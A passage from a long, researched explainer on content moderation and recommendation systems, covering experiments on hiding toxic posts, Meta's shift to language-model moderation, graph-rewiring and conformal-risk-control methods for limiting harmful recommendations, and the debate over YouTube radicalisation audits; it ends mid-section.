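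Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. Meta has also rejected a similar claim about antisemitic content. Both sides could be right about hateful comments, since abuse of politicians can surge without much effect on the average across everything people view on Facebook. Meta also counts only what its current rules prohibit. Even if the group's count is accurate, a comparison over time cannot separate the effects of looser moderation, angrier politics and recommendations.

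### What hiding toxic posts costs in engagement

Executives at Facebook worried that integrity measures would reduce engagement, and the best experimental evidence suggests they had reason to. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what participants saw for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group without telling them.

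A classifier estimated what fraction of human raters would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies the treated group would have seen, leaving an average toxicity 73% below the control group's.

People in the treated group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook in the browser, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. A combined index of engagement on the three platforms fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that filters toxic posts may therefore lose some of its audience to competitors that do not.

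The posts and comments that treated participants wrote were also 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. This benefits other users, but the platform earns nothing from it directly.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, which suggests that they clicked on material they would have preferred not to see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that users are not necessarily worse off when engagement falls.

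A newer experiment supports that distinction. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed that demoted very active posters and toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content, while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The feed resembles the Sparing Sharing proposal that Zuckerberg weakened. The result doesn't remove the commercial objection, though, because enjoyment isn't the same as advertising revenue.

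The loss may be different for the content that platforms actually demote. The browser experiment hid rude text from heavy desktop users, but conspiracy videos are often politely worded. No comparable experiment has established what YouTube or Facebook loses by demoting borderline material.

### Where manual tuning works well

Stray and colleagues estimate that building a new category takes months or years. Engineers can change an existing threshold much faster, as Facebook did several times around the 2020 election. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta adjusted its detection technology, which cut views of violent content on Facebook by about a fifth.

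Changing a filter's threshold affects only items that score between the old cutoff and the new one, and the change is as easy to reverse as a blocklist. Executives can also withdraw a useful measure overnight, so easy reversal helps most when a company wants the filter to work.

Filtering may also help by changing what the ranking model learns, since people cannot click on what they never see. Li and colleagues tested this with simulated YouTube viewers over 30 rounds of recommendations. In one comparison, harmful recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without the filter and fell by 0.9 points when the filter moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list. The effect was concentrated on the homepage. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no such change among real users. The platforms still selected equally toxic posts for people whose extension hid toxic posts and for people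 whose extension did not, so engineers will probably need to keep the filter running.

### Language models as content raters

Large language models now do much of the rating that people used to do. By June 2026 they had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so human judgements still influence the system indirectly. X uses a version of its Grok model to label new posts for spam and safety violations, according to dicemanorama (2026). YouTube's borderline filter still starts with human evaluators, according to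 the company's published description.

A language model can shorten the second step of the cycle. When a rule changes, engineers need thousands of new labels to retrain a conventional classifier, but they can give a language model a revised written instruction and test it on a much smaller set. Meta reports that its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and handle slang and local context better. In the first half of 2026 it also credited language models with reducing nudity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook.

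In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. These are averages, so performance could improve overall while getting worse in a less common language. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or more.

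The same article reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025, though the group may simply have received more complaints. Some automated errors also have causes other than language models. When Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings protest movement for about 90 minutes in October 2026, Meta blamed network security software that had detected a tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts.

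Automation also changes how errors occur, because a fault in a central system can affect millions of posts at once, while a tired reviewer's mistakes are scattered. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. The company says that people still write its policies, test the models and make the most consequential decisions, and that it continuously checks the models' accuracy after deployment.

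Outsiders will find those checks harder to trust as Meta begins using AI to measure prevalence too. If the model that estimates how much hateful content remains misses the same posts as the model that removes it, prevalence will appear lower than it is. Meta could guard against this by having people who speak the relevant languages label a random sample of posts without seeing the model's labels.

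## Algorithms meant to replace manual tuning

Engineers who tune a filter by hand have to revisit its threshold whenever the ranking model or the content changes. Researchers have proposed two automated alternatives. Graph rewiring replaces individual recommendations that keep viewers among radical videos. Conformal risk control calculates how strict a filter must be to keep unwanted recommendations below a chosen limit. Both methods adjust the output of a finished recommendation model without retraining it.

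### Measuring how hard it is to leave radical videos

*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) models a video site as a graph. Each video is a node labelled radical or neutral, with edges to the videos the site recommends next. An imaginary viewer follows these recommendations at random, choosing those near the top of the list more often.

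A radical video's segregation score is the average number of steps this random walk takes from it to a neutral video. If p(u,v) is the probability of moving from video u to video v, the score of u is

z(u) = 1 + Σ p(u,v) × z(v)

where the sum covers all of u's recommendations and neutral videos have a score of 0.

The aim is to lower the highest score in the graph with a limited number of swaps. Each swap replaces a radical video in another radical video's list with a neutral one. Every list must keep a set share of its original relevance, such as 90%.

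Finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly on every large graph. Even coming within a fixed factor of the best answer is NP-hard. But finding the best single swap is quick, so Fabbri and colleagues do that repeatedly:

1. For each radical video, find the most relevant neutral video that it does not yet recommend.
2. List the swaps that would keep enough relevance.
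3. Calculate how far each would lower the highest score.
4. Make the best swap, update the scores and start again.

A shortcut makes the third step fast. Suppose u's list loses v, which viewers chose with probability p, and gains a neutral video. The score of any radical video h then falls by

F(h,u) × z(v) ÷ (1/p + F(v,u))

where F(h,u) is the average number of times a viewer who starts at h watches u before reaching a neutral video.

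### A graph of four videos

Take three radical videos, A, B and C, and one neutral video, N. Each has two recommendations, and viewers choose either with a probability of 50%. A recommends B and C, B recommends A and C, C recommends A and N, and N recommends A and B. The equations are:

z(A) = 1 + ½z(B) + ½z(C)
z(B) = 1 + ½z(A) + ½z(C)
z(C) = 1 + ½z(A)

Their solution is 6 steps for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. C already recommends N, which leaves four possible swaps if relevance is no obstacle:

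| Change | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| A recommends N instead of B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A recommends N instead of C | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| B recommends N instead of A | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| B recommends N instead of C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The algorithm picks the first swap, which halves the highest score. The shortcut gives the same result. F(A,A) is 8/3 and F(B,A) is 2, so A's score falls by (8/3 × 6) ÷ (2 + 2) = 4. A second swap, in B's list, brings the highest score down to 2. Every radical video then recommends N, and the algorithm has nothing left to change.

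### Results on YouTube and news data

Fabbri and colleagues used video links and channel labels from a 2020 audit of YouTube. They counted three of the audit's categories as radical: the alt-right, the milder alt-lite and the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of contrarian commentators. Their larger graphs contained 105,143 videos, 43% of them radical. They fitted a model to the audit's links and used its top 5, 10 or 20 suggestions as the recommendation lists, instead of YouTube's own lists.

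With ten recommendations per video and a relevance limit of 90%, 50 swaps among more than a million recommendations lowered the highest score by almost 80%. With five per video, the score fell by over 40% within ten swaps but stopped falling after about 30. In a second test, on news articles labelled reliable or unreliable, 20 swaps lowered the highest score by at least 60%.

The 80% fall still left the highest score at around 150, down from 718, and that is more radical videos than anyone would watch in a row. If the chance of leaving were the same at every step, a viewer who followed ten recommendations from the worst-placed video would reach a neutral one about 1% of the time before the swaps and 7% after them. The score also starts from a radical video, so it measures how hard it is to leave radical videos but not how people reach them from moderate ones.

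### Counting total exposure instead

The walk in this method ends at the first neutral video, but real viewers keep watching. In the four-video graph, both of N's recommendations are radical videos. Even after the two swaps, two-thirds of a continuing viewer's views would be of radical videos, down from 86%.

Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, therefore changed the objective. Their viewer can start at any video and has a fixed chance of stopping after each one. Every video also has a harm rating between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no label. The quantity to minimise is

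Total exposure = Σ (expected viewings of video j by a viewer who starts at i) × (harm rating of j)

summed over all starting videos i and all videos j.

This problem is NP-hard too, but here repeatedly making the best swap is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction. The guarantee requires enough "safe" videos, from which no chain of recommendations leads to harmful ones, and 80% of the real graphs met this condition. The guarantee does not apply if swaps have to preserve relevance, as they would on any real platform. It also assumes that each swap's effect is calculated exactly, whereas the researchers' fast algorithm, Gamine, uses an approximation to shortlist candidates.

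On YouTube graphs with hundreds of thousands of recommendations, 100 swaps halved total exposure while every list kept at least 95% of its relevance. So few swaps were enough because a small number of videos attract a very large share of the recommendations. The news graphs had no such concentration, and harmful and harmless articles linked to each other more, so each swap reduced exposure much less.

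Under strict relevance limits, Gamine also beat the earlier algorithm on that algorithm's own measure. But when lists had to keep 99% of their relevance, Gamine often replaced a harmful video with one that was equally or more harmful. Such a swap can still reduce total exposure if the new video leads to less harmful ones, but a platform would struggle to defend it.

The results depend on who labels the videos and how. Coupette and colleagues found that when antifeminist videos also counted as harmful, Fabbri's algorithm could not lower its score at all on the same YouTube data. They also warn that someone could use Gamine against minorities by rating their content as highly harmful. Both methods treat the graph as fixed and the same for everyone, but real recommendations differ between users and change constantly. A platform would have to recalculate the swaps whenever its recommendation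 lists changed.

### Calculating the filter's threshold

Conformal risk control sets the strictness of a filter without changing the links. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and De Toni, Purificato and colleagues applied it to unwanted recommendations in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

The filter scores each candidate and drops those below a threshold, λ, so a higher λ is stricter. To choose λ, the platform takes a calibration set of n users whose reactions it already knows. For each user it calculates what share of the filtered list they flagged as unwanted. R(λ) is the average of these shares, B is the largest value a share can have, and α is the limit the platform wants to meet. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

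n/(n+1) × R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

With 999 users, B = 1 and a limit of 5%, the condition is 0.999 × R(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the observed risk R(λ) may be at most about 4.9%. The small margin is there in case the next user flags their whole list. If 1,000 users have an average share of 5%, their shares add up to 50, and subtracting 1 for the next user leaves 49 for the other 999. If thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gave observed risks of 5.0%, 4.6% and 2.8%, the platform would use 0.4.

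The next user's expected share is then at most 5%, provided that the 1,000 users are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. In that case nothing sets the next user apart from the rest, so their expected share is the average over all 1,000, which the formula keeps within the limit. The guarantee holds however bad the ranking model is, but the filter has to remove more when the model is bad.

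The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases a user's flagged share. Removing items can increase this share, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it cannot. If a user flags one video in a list of 20 and the filter removes ten others, the share rises from 5% to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely when this condition does not hold. Their remedy, which De Toni and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to replace each user's share with the highest share they would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to cases where the condition does not hold.

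### The test on Kuaishou

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset, which covers 27,285 users over a month in April and May 2022 and records 12 kinds of feedback. Only about 29% of users gave any negative feedback. Of the 7,601 users De Toni and colleagues analysed, 60% flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they watched.

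The main experiment used 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and lists of 20 recommendations. With each of four scoring models, the filter kept unwanted videos at or below the chosen limit. Removing videos without replacing them shortened users' lists, and at a limit of zero it left the lists empty. A second version therefore filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged. This preserved more of the ranking's quality, but both versions lost relevant new videos.

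Reusing old videos initially broke the limit because some users flagged a video only when they saw it again. The limit held once the researchers excluded videos that the user had skipped without watching the first time.

De Toni and colleagues randomly divided the ordinary viewing records, all from the same month, into training, calibration and test data. This favoured the method because it made the calibration and test data alike by design. The experiment could not show how the threshold would perform after a breaking news event or a change of ranking model.

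### What the guarantee leaves out

Limiting flagged videos does not necessarily limit hateful ones. The Kuaishou data include clicks on both "Do not recommend" and "Report", so a dull video can count as much as a racist one. People who welcome hateful material, like the sympathetic reader of the secret-cabal post, rarely flag it, so their feeds could easily stay within the limit while being full of such posts. A platform could use reviewers' judgements instead of users' flags, but the guarantee would then depend on how the reviewers define hate and how accurately they identify it.

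The limit is also only an average. A flagged share of 5% could mean that every list of 20 videos contains one flagged video, or that 50 users in 1,000 flag everything they see and the other 950 flag nothing. De Toni and colleagues found that people who flag often have a disproportionate influence on the common threshold, so the filter removes more than necessary for everyone else. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) found that a small coordinated group can degrade recommendations for other users, and proposed giving each user a separate guarantee instead of one for all users together.

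A 5% limit would be far too lax for hateful content. Meta estimated that even violent and graphic posts made up only about 0.2% of Facebook views in mid-2026. With a limit of 0.1%, a calibration set of 999 users would allow no flagged items, because the formula sets aside the full 0.1% for the next user. A platform would need labelled lists from many thousands of users to set a useful threshold.

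A platform using conformal risk control would need new labels after every major change, because a calculated threshold goes out of date just as a hand-set one does. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in the mix of cases by giving some cases more weight, but platforms seldom know the new mix when a crisis begins. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, an October 2026 refinement, still assumes exchangeable data and a fixed model. The method therefore automates the choice of threshold, but people still have to label the data and choose the limit. It also does not cap the number of acceptable items the filter removes.

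A filter that caught every harmful item might still not prevent indirect harm. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful items, though users can find them elsewhere. In the model, each choice pulls a person's tastes towards the chosen item, so harmless recommendations can make someone more likely to seek out harmful material later. The paper's algorithms account for this effect and did up to 77% better than simpler ones at combining clicks with low harm. The tests used partly simulated film choices, so they do not establish that real tastes shift this way.

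### Use by platforms

No platform has publicly reported using graph rewiring or conformal risk control to limit hateful or radical recommendations. The experiments with both methods used stored data, so nobody has measured how viewers would respond to the altered lists.

Meta has automated a related task, deciding which posts human reviewers check first. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes how Meta ranks posts by a single score that combines many risk models, some handwritten and some learned. Each model's reliability changes as violations change, so Meta uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its earlier choices, to keep adjusting each model's weight. This deals with the shifting conditions that undermine a fixed threshold, but it doesn't limit how much harmful material users see.

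## The 2020 audit of radicalisation pathways on YouTube

Changing a platform's recommendations is worthwhile only if they lead people to radical videos or keep them watching such videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", a New York Times essay of March 2018, that YouTube was potentially "one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the 21st century", because its algorithm seemed to keep people watching by offering them videos more extreme than the ones they had started with.

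Tufekci admitted that evidence was hard to get. She relied on Guillaume Chaslot, the former Google engineer who later co-wrote the study of conspiracy recommendations. His software had searched YouTube for "Trump" or "Clinton" with no viewing history, and the recommendations tended to favour whichever candidate it had searched for. As Noahpinion objects in *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, one-sided recommendations are not necessarily extreme and do not show that anyone's views changed.

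Later that year Rebecca Lewis, a communication scholar, described a different route in a report for the research institute Data & Society. She started with popular political YouTubers, added their frequent guests, and found a mostly right-leaning network whose members defined themselves against the mainstream media. They introduced their audiences to each other by appearing on each other's shows. Joe Rogan, for instance, interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, so a viewer could get from Rogan to Spencer without algorithmic recommendations.

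### How the audit sorted channels

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of these ideas. The researchers gathered channels from published lists, keyword searches and YouTube's links between channels. Two of them then watched at least five minutes of each channel that was not on the initial lists and assigned it to a community.

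| Group | Who belongs to it | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Dark Web | Academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, without necessarily endorsing extreme views | 85 |
| Alt-lite | Activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with related ideas | 112 |
| Alt-right | White supremacists, including supporters of an all-white state | 84 |
| Media | Established and alternative outlets, for comparison | 68 |

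The two researchers agreed on about 76% of the channels and discussed the rest until they reached a decision. They reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels and treated watching those channels as a proxy for radicalisation.

The published study covers 349 channels, 330,925 videos and 72 million comments by 6 million users, plus 2,474,044 video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations. RealKM (2020) reports higher counts from an earlier draft, including 360 channels and more than 79 million comments.

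The media group is a weak control for political interest. Its most viewed channels include GQ, Glamour and Cosmopolitan, and the researchers had to leave out some outlets with more than 15,000 videos. Someone who comments on fashion videos may be unlikely to move to the Alt-right for reasons unrelated to YouTube.

### Commenters who moved to the Alt-right

YouTube does not publish viewing histories, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed people's comments. They selected users who had commented on only one kind of channel in a given period and checked whether the same users later commented on Alt-right videos. An appendix to the 2019 version of the paper gives the counts behind the results. These are the ones for people selected in 2017:

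| Commented in 2017 only on | Users | Still commenting in 2018 | Commented on the Alt-right in 2018 | Share of those still commenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 | 12.0% |
| Alt-lite | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 | 12.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 | 6.9% |
| Media | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 | 3.6% |

The percentages leave out people who had stopped commenting on the channels in the study. Of everyone selected from the two milder communities in 2017, 6% commented on an Alt-right video the following year, compared with 1% of the media group. Most of these people commented on only one or two such videos.

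Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web, while no more than 6% came from the media group. The researchers had selected about 1.7 times as many people from the two milder communities as from the media group, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

People also moved in the other direction. The researchers repeated the procedure for 69,241 users who had started with the Alt-right in 2017, of whom 29,987 were still commenting in 2018. Of these, 45% commented on Alt-lite channels, 30% on the Intellectual Dark Web and 54% on the media channels. These rates are higher than those in the table partly because the other communities are much larger than the Alt-right. But they suggest that many commenters were watching a wider range of channels, not just moving from mild to extreme ones.

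Comments are also an imperfect record of viewing. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, pointed out that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments, and that people may comment to provoke. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had checked for provocation by reading 900 random comments, of which only five criticised the video. They were less convincing on how often viewers comment, because they wrote that Alt-right videos received nearly one comment for every five views by 2018, but their own totals for that year, 2.7 million comments and 106 million views, give about one in 39.

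Between 2017 and 2018, comments on Alt-right channels more than doubled while views fell slightly, and comments on the media channels rose almost fivefold with no increase in views. Some people who appear to have migrated may therefore have been watching Alt-right videos for years before they began to comment.

Even if every new commenter was a new viewer, the data would not show that recommendations had brought them there. A comment does not record whether someone arrived through a recommendation, a search, a link on another site or a guest appearance of the kind Lewis described. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their work offers "little insight on why these radicalization pipelines exist".

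### Simulated walks through recommendations

The researchers collected YouTube's recommendations between May and July 2019 through connections in four countries, without logging in. They separated the videos suggested beside the one being watched from the related channels listed on a channel's page. For each type, they drew a graph linking channels to the ones recommended from them. They then simulated 10,000 walks of five steps from each group, starting more often at channels with many subscribers and following common recommendations more often than rare ones.

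| Start and destination | Reached through channel recommendations | Reached through video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite to Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
| Intellectual Dark Web to Alt-right | 1.5% | Not stated |
| Intellectual Dark Web to Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Media to Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media to Alt-lite | Just under 1% | 1.5% |

About one walk in 25 from the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right through channel pages, compared with only one in 2,000 through suggested videos. Even the video figures are probably too high, because more than three-quarters of video recommendations led to channels outside the study and the simulation did not allow the walker to follow them. The researchers gave the channel simulation more weight because it ended the walk in such cases.

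These walks cannot explain the migration, because the comments run up to 2018 and the recommendations date from mid-2019, after YouTube had begun to filter borderline videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues noted that YouTube might have promoted the Alt-right more widely in the past, and that a viewing history could change the results completely. They described their evidence of radicalisation as strong but declined to make "bold claims" about the algorithm. Later writers have not always distinguished between evidence of radicalisation and evidence that the algorithm caused it. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) credits the audit with showing how algorithmic recommendations could put users on pathways to extremist content.

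### The reply that recommendations favour the mainstream

Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded in December 2019 that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They studied 816 channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers, that devoted over 30% of their content to American politics or culture. Their software recorded recommendations every day without a viewing history. They then estimated how often viewers of one channel saw recommendations of another:

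Impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The 10 stands for the top ten recommendations beside each video. If channel A had 1,000 views and a fifth of its recommendations led to channel B, A's viewers would have seen B recommended 2,000 times.

By this measure, recommendations flowed from small independent channels to large media organisations. Viewers of conspiracy channels saw 5.5 million more recommendations a day for the "Partisan Right" group, dominated by Fox News, than that group's viewers saw for conspiracy channels. The 37 "White Identitarian" channels received almost no recommendations. Independent socialist and social-justice channels were also disadvantaged, so the pattern was not simply a bias against the right. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for the claim that recommendations keep viewers among similar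 channels, since 51% of recommendations from centre-left mainstream media stayed within that group. They found no support for the claims that YouTube favours the right or leads viewers to extremes.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a viewer with no watch history who followed YouTube's video suggestions in 2019 would rarely have come across white supremacists. Neither study measured what YouTube recommended to people who already watched political videos, or what it had recommended to anyone in 2016 or 2017.

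### Objections to the reply

Sancho McCann made the most damaging criticism in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, where he rewrote the paper's abstract to say that it applied only to new users with no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had acknowledged this limitation but doubted its importance, because it seemed "counter-intuitive" for YouTube to use vastly different criteria for people who log in. Yet the same criteria can produce very different recommendations when the system has a record of what someone has watched, as Schellingerhout and colleagues found with their test accounts. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which also took personalisation into account, compared YouTube with Reddit and Gab and found that YouTube promoted extreme content.

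The timing is also a problem, because Ledwich and Zaitsev described the algorithm in its "current state", after the 2019 filter had begun to work. If the filter kept conspiracy channels out of recommendations, their result is evidence that it succeeded, and does not contradict what Tufekci wrote about YouTube a year before the filter existed. Recommendations made without a viewing history may also favour large channels only because popularity is the best available predictor of what an unknown viewer will watch. In that case, "actively discourages" is too strong.

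The channel categories are also open to dispute. Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer each watched more than 60 hours of video and applied a label when at least two of them agreed. They agreed well on left, right and centre but poorly on labels such as "Provocateur" and "Revolutionary". Ledwich and Zaitsev give Stefan Molyneux as an example of a White Identitarian, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put his channel in the Alt-lite. Moving it to the Alt-right would add 193 million views to the roughly 310 million Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted for that whole category. It would also mean that many of the users who appeared to migrate to the Alt-right had been watching it all along.

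In 2022 the two researchers and Anton Laukemper published a follow-up, *Radical bubbles on YouTube?*, using automated accounts with different political preferences and viewing histories. YouTube recommended most accounts more of what they already watched, but the effect was moderate, and weak for accounts that watched conspiracy or QAnon channels. The effect was stronger on the homepage than beside the video. Every political account except the one that watched mainstream media received fewer mainstream recommendations than an account with no viewing history. The follow-up supports the earlier doubts about extreme rabbit holes, but shows that the 2019 study overstated how strongly YouTube steers political viewers towards the mainstream.

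### Supply and demand as a rival explanation

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, offered another explanation for the growth of the far right on YouTube. In a working paper that circulated in 2019, they mocked the prevailing account as the "Zombie Bite" theory, in which exposure to far-right videos infects a moderate audience. Horta Ribeiro (2019) replied that the paper raised "interesting criticism".

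According to Munger and Phillips, an audience for white nationalist videos already existed, but broadcasters offered it nothing close to its views. YouTube made such videos cheap to produce. One person with a webcam could fill hours of airtime and earn money from viewers' donations, even after YouTube cut off advertising. To explain the demand, they point to unemployment and social isolation, which earlier studies had linked to far-right sympathies, and to the sense of community a channel can give its followers.

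Munger and Phillips's main evidence comes from 35 right-wing channels in Lewis's network. Views of Alt-lite and Alt-right videos peaked in 2017 and then fell steeply, although both groups were uploading more. Views of videos by more conventional conservatives kept growing or levelled off. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had been conservatives who watched the far right because nothing closer to their opinions was available, and left when better matches appeared. A recommender that pushed people steadily towards extremes should have produced the opposite trend.

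The fall began well before the 2019 filter, but Munger and Phillips acknowledge that an unannounced change to the recommendations could have caused it. They also counted each video's views under the month it was uploaded, so recent videos had less time to attract viewers. This affected conservative videos too, so it cannot explain why the groups diverged. However, when the researchers repeated the count in May 2020, old conservative videos had gained so many views that the original trends were difficult to see. About 10% of the Alt-right videos had also disappeared, compared with 1% of the conservative ones.

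Munger and Phillips's supply and demand theory includes recommendations among the things that help creators find an audience. A recommender could lead someone who already held far-right views to a channel they would never have found alone, which would increase consumption without changing any beliefs. Munger and Phillips chiefly dispute the claim that the videos turned moderates into extremists.

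Under both explanations, people would move from milder to more extreme channels, and YouTube would recommend extreme videos mainly to those who like them. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the recommendations while keeping the audience and the videos the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 Alt-lite viewers go on to watch the Alt-right, and YouTube stops recommending Alt-right videos to a random half of them. If 95 per 1,000 in that half still reach those videos through searches and links, demand explains most of the movement. If only 20 do, recommendations explain most of it. Neither result would show whether the videos had changed anyone's beliefs.

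In a project for the Social Data Research Fellowship, Munger proposed testing a different part of the theory, whether the comments on a channel's earlier videos predict the content of its later ones. If they do, creators are adapting to their audience, and removing the advertising income from extreme videos might discourage creators from making them. If committed ideologues make most of the videos, demoting or banning them would be more effective. The test would not show how viewers found the channel.

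Only YouTube could run the experiment with withheld recommendations. Outsiders have had to use automated viewers or volunteers' browsing records. The browsing records at least show which page a person came from and what they watched before. One outside study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022), found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people watching other kinds of video, and that those who saw and followed such recommendations were often already subscribers.

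## What YouTube viewers' browsing records show

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of such browsing records. It uses data from a panel whose members let the audience-measurement company Nielsen log the web pages they visit on their computers. The study analysed the records of 309,813 Americans who opened YouTube at least once between January 2016 and December 2019, and who together watched videos more than 21 million times. Three of the four years came before YouTube began to filter borderline videos, so the records cover the period Tufekci was writing about.

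### The audience for far-right channels, 2016 to 2019

Hosseinmardi and colleagues took their channel labels from the audits by Horta Ribeiro's team and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. They merged the labels into six categories: far left, left, centre, right, far right and "anti-woke", meaning channels that oppose progressive movements but don't necessarily call themselves conservative. This gave them 974 labelled channels. Each video received its channel's label, so a cooking video from a far-right channel counts as far right.

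About a fifth of the videos had disappeared from YouTube. For many of these, the researchers used classifiers to infer the category, partly from the other videos and news sites the same person had visited. They kept only confident matches, so the totals for each category are minimums.

The researchers grouped viewers each month by the category they watched most. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. But far-right channels' share of all YouTube watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, so a small audience was watching more. In an average month, an estimated 335,209 Americans watched at least one far-right video. Anti-woke channels had more than twice as many viewers, and their share of watch time more than tripled, from 0.31% to 1.02%.

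Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little support for the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right. From one month to the next, 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. The anti-woke group grew much bigger than the far-right one, so these percentages don't show which way more viewers moved. If the anti-woke group were three times the size, equal numbers would have moved in each direction.

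At a rate of 2% a month, more than a fifth of the anti-woke group would make the move at least once in a year, if everyone had the same chance each month. That is no lower than the rate of migration among commenters. Many of these moves may mean little, though, because one minute of political video in a month was enough to place someone in a group.

### How viewers reached the videos

The Nielsen records do not show what YouTube recommended, but they do show which page a person opened just before each video.

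| Page opened before the video | Far-right videos | Centre videos | Left videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| A page outside YouTube | 41% | 40% | 34% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| A search | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| A channel's page | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Another YouTube page | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that viewers were almost twice as likely to reach a far-right video from elsewhere as from a previous video. They count the homepage as "elsewhere", although it too consists largely of recommendations. Adding homepage arrivals to the first row gives 44% for the far right, 41% for the centre and 51% for the left. Some of these viewers will have followed a playlist or a link in a description instead of a recommendation. Other viewers will have clicked a recommendation in a second browser tab, which the records can misattribute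 to an outside page.

Recommendations could therefore account for a large minority of views of far-right videos, but far-right channels do not seem to have depended on them more than other political channels did. Facebook's finding that its tools led to 64% of joins to extremist groups lacks a comparable figure for other groups.

People in the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. This fits the theory that they already wanted such material, but the correlation does not show whether they found the websites or the videos first. The correlation may also be slightly inflated, because the classifiers used people's news reading to label missing videos.

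### Why a falling share counts against a simple rabbit hole

If recommendations led people steadily towards extremes, far-right videos should become more common during a viewing session. If the probability that a video was far right rose by one percentage point with each video, it would be 19 points higher at the twentieth video than at the first.

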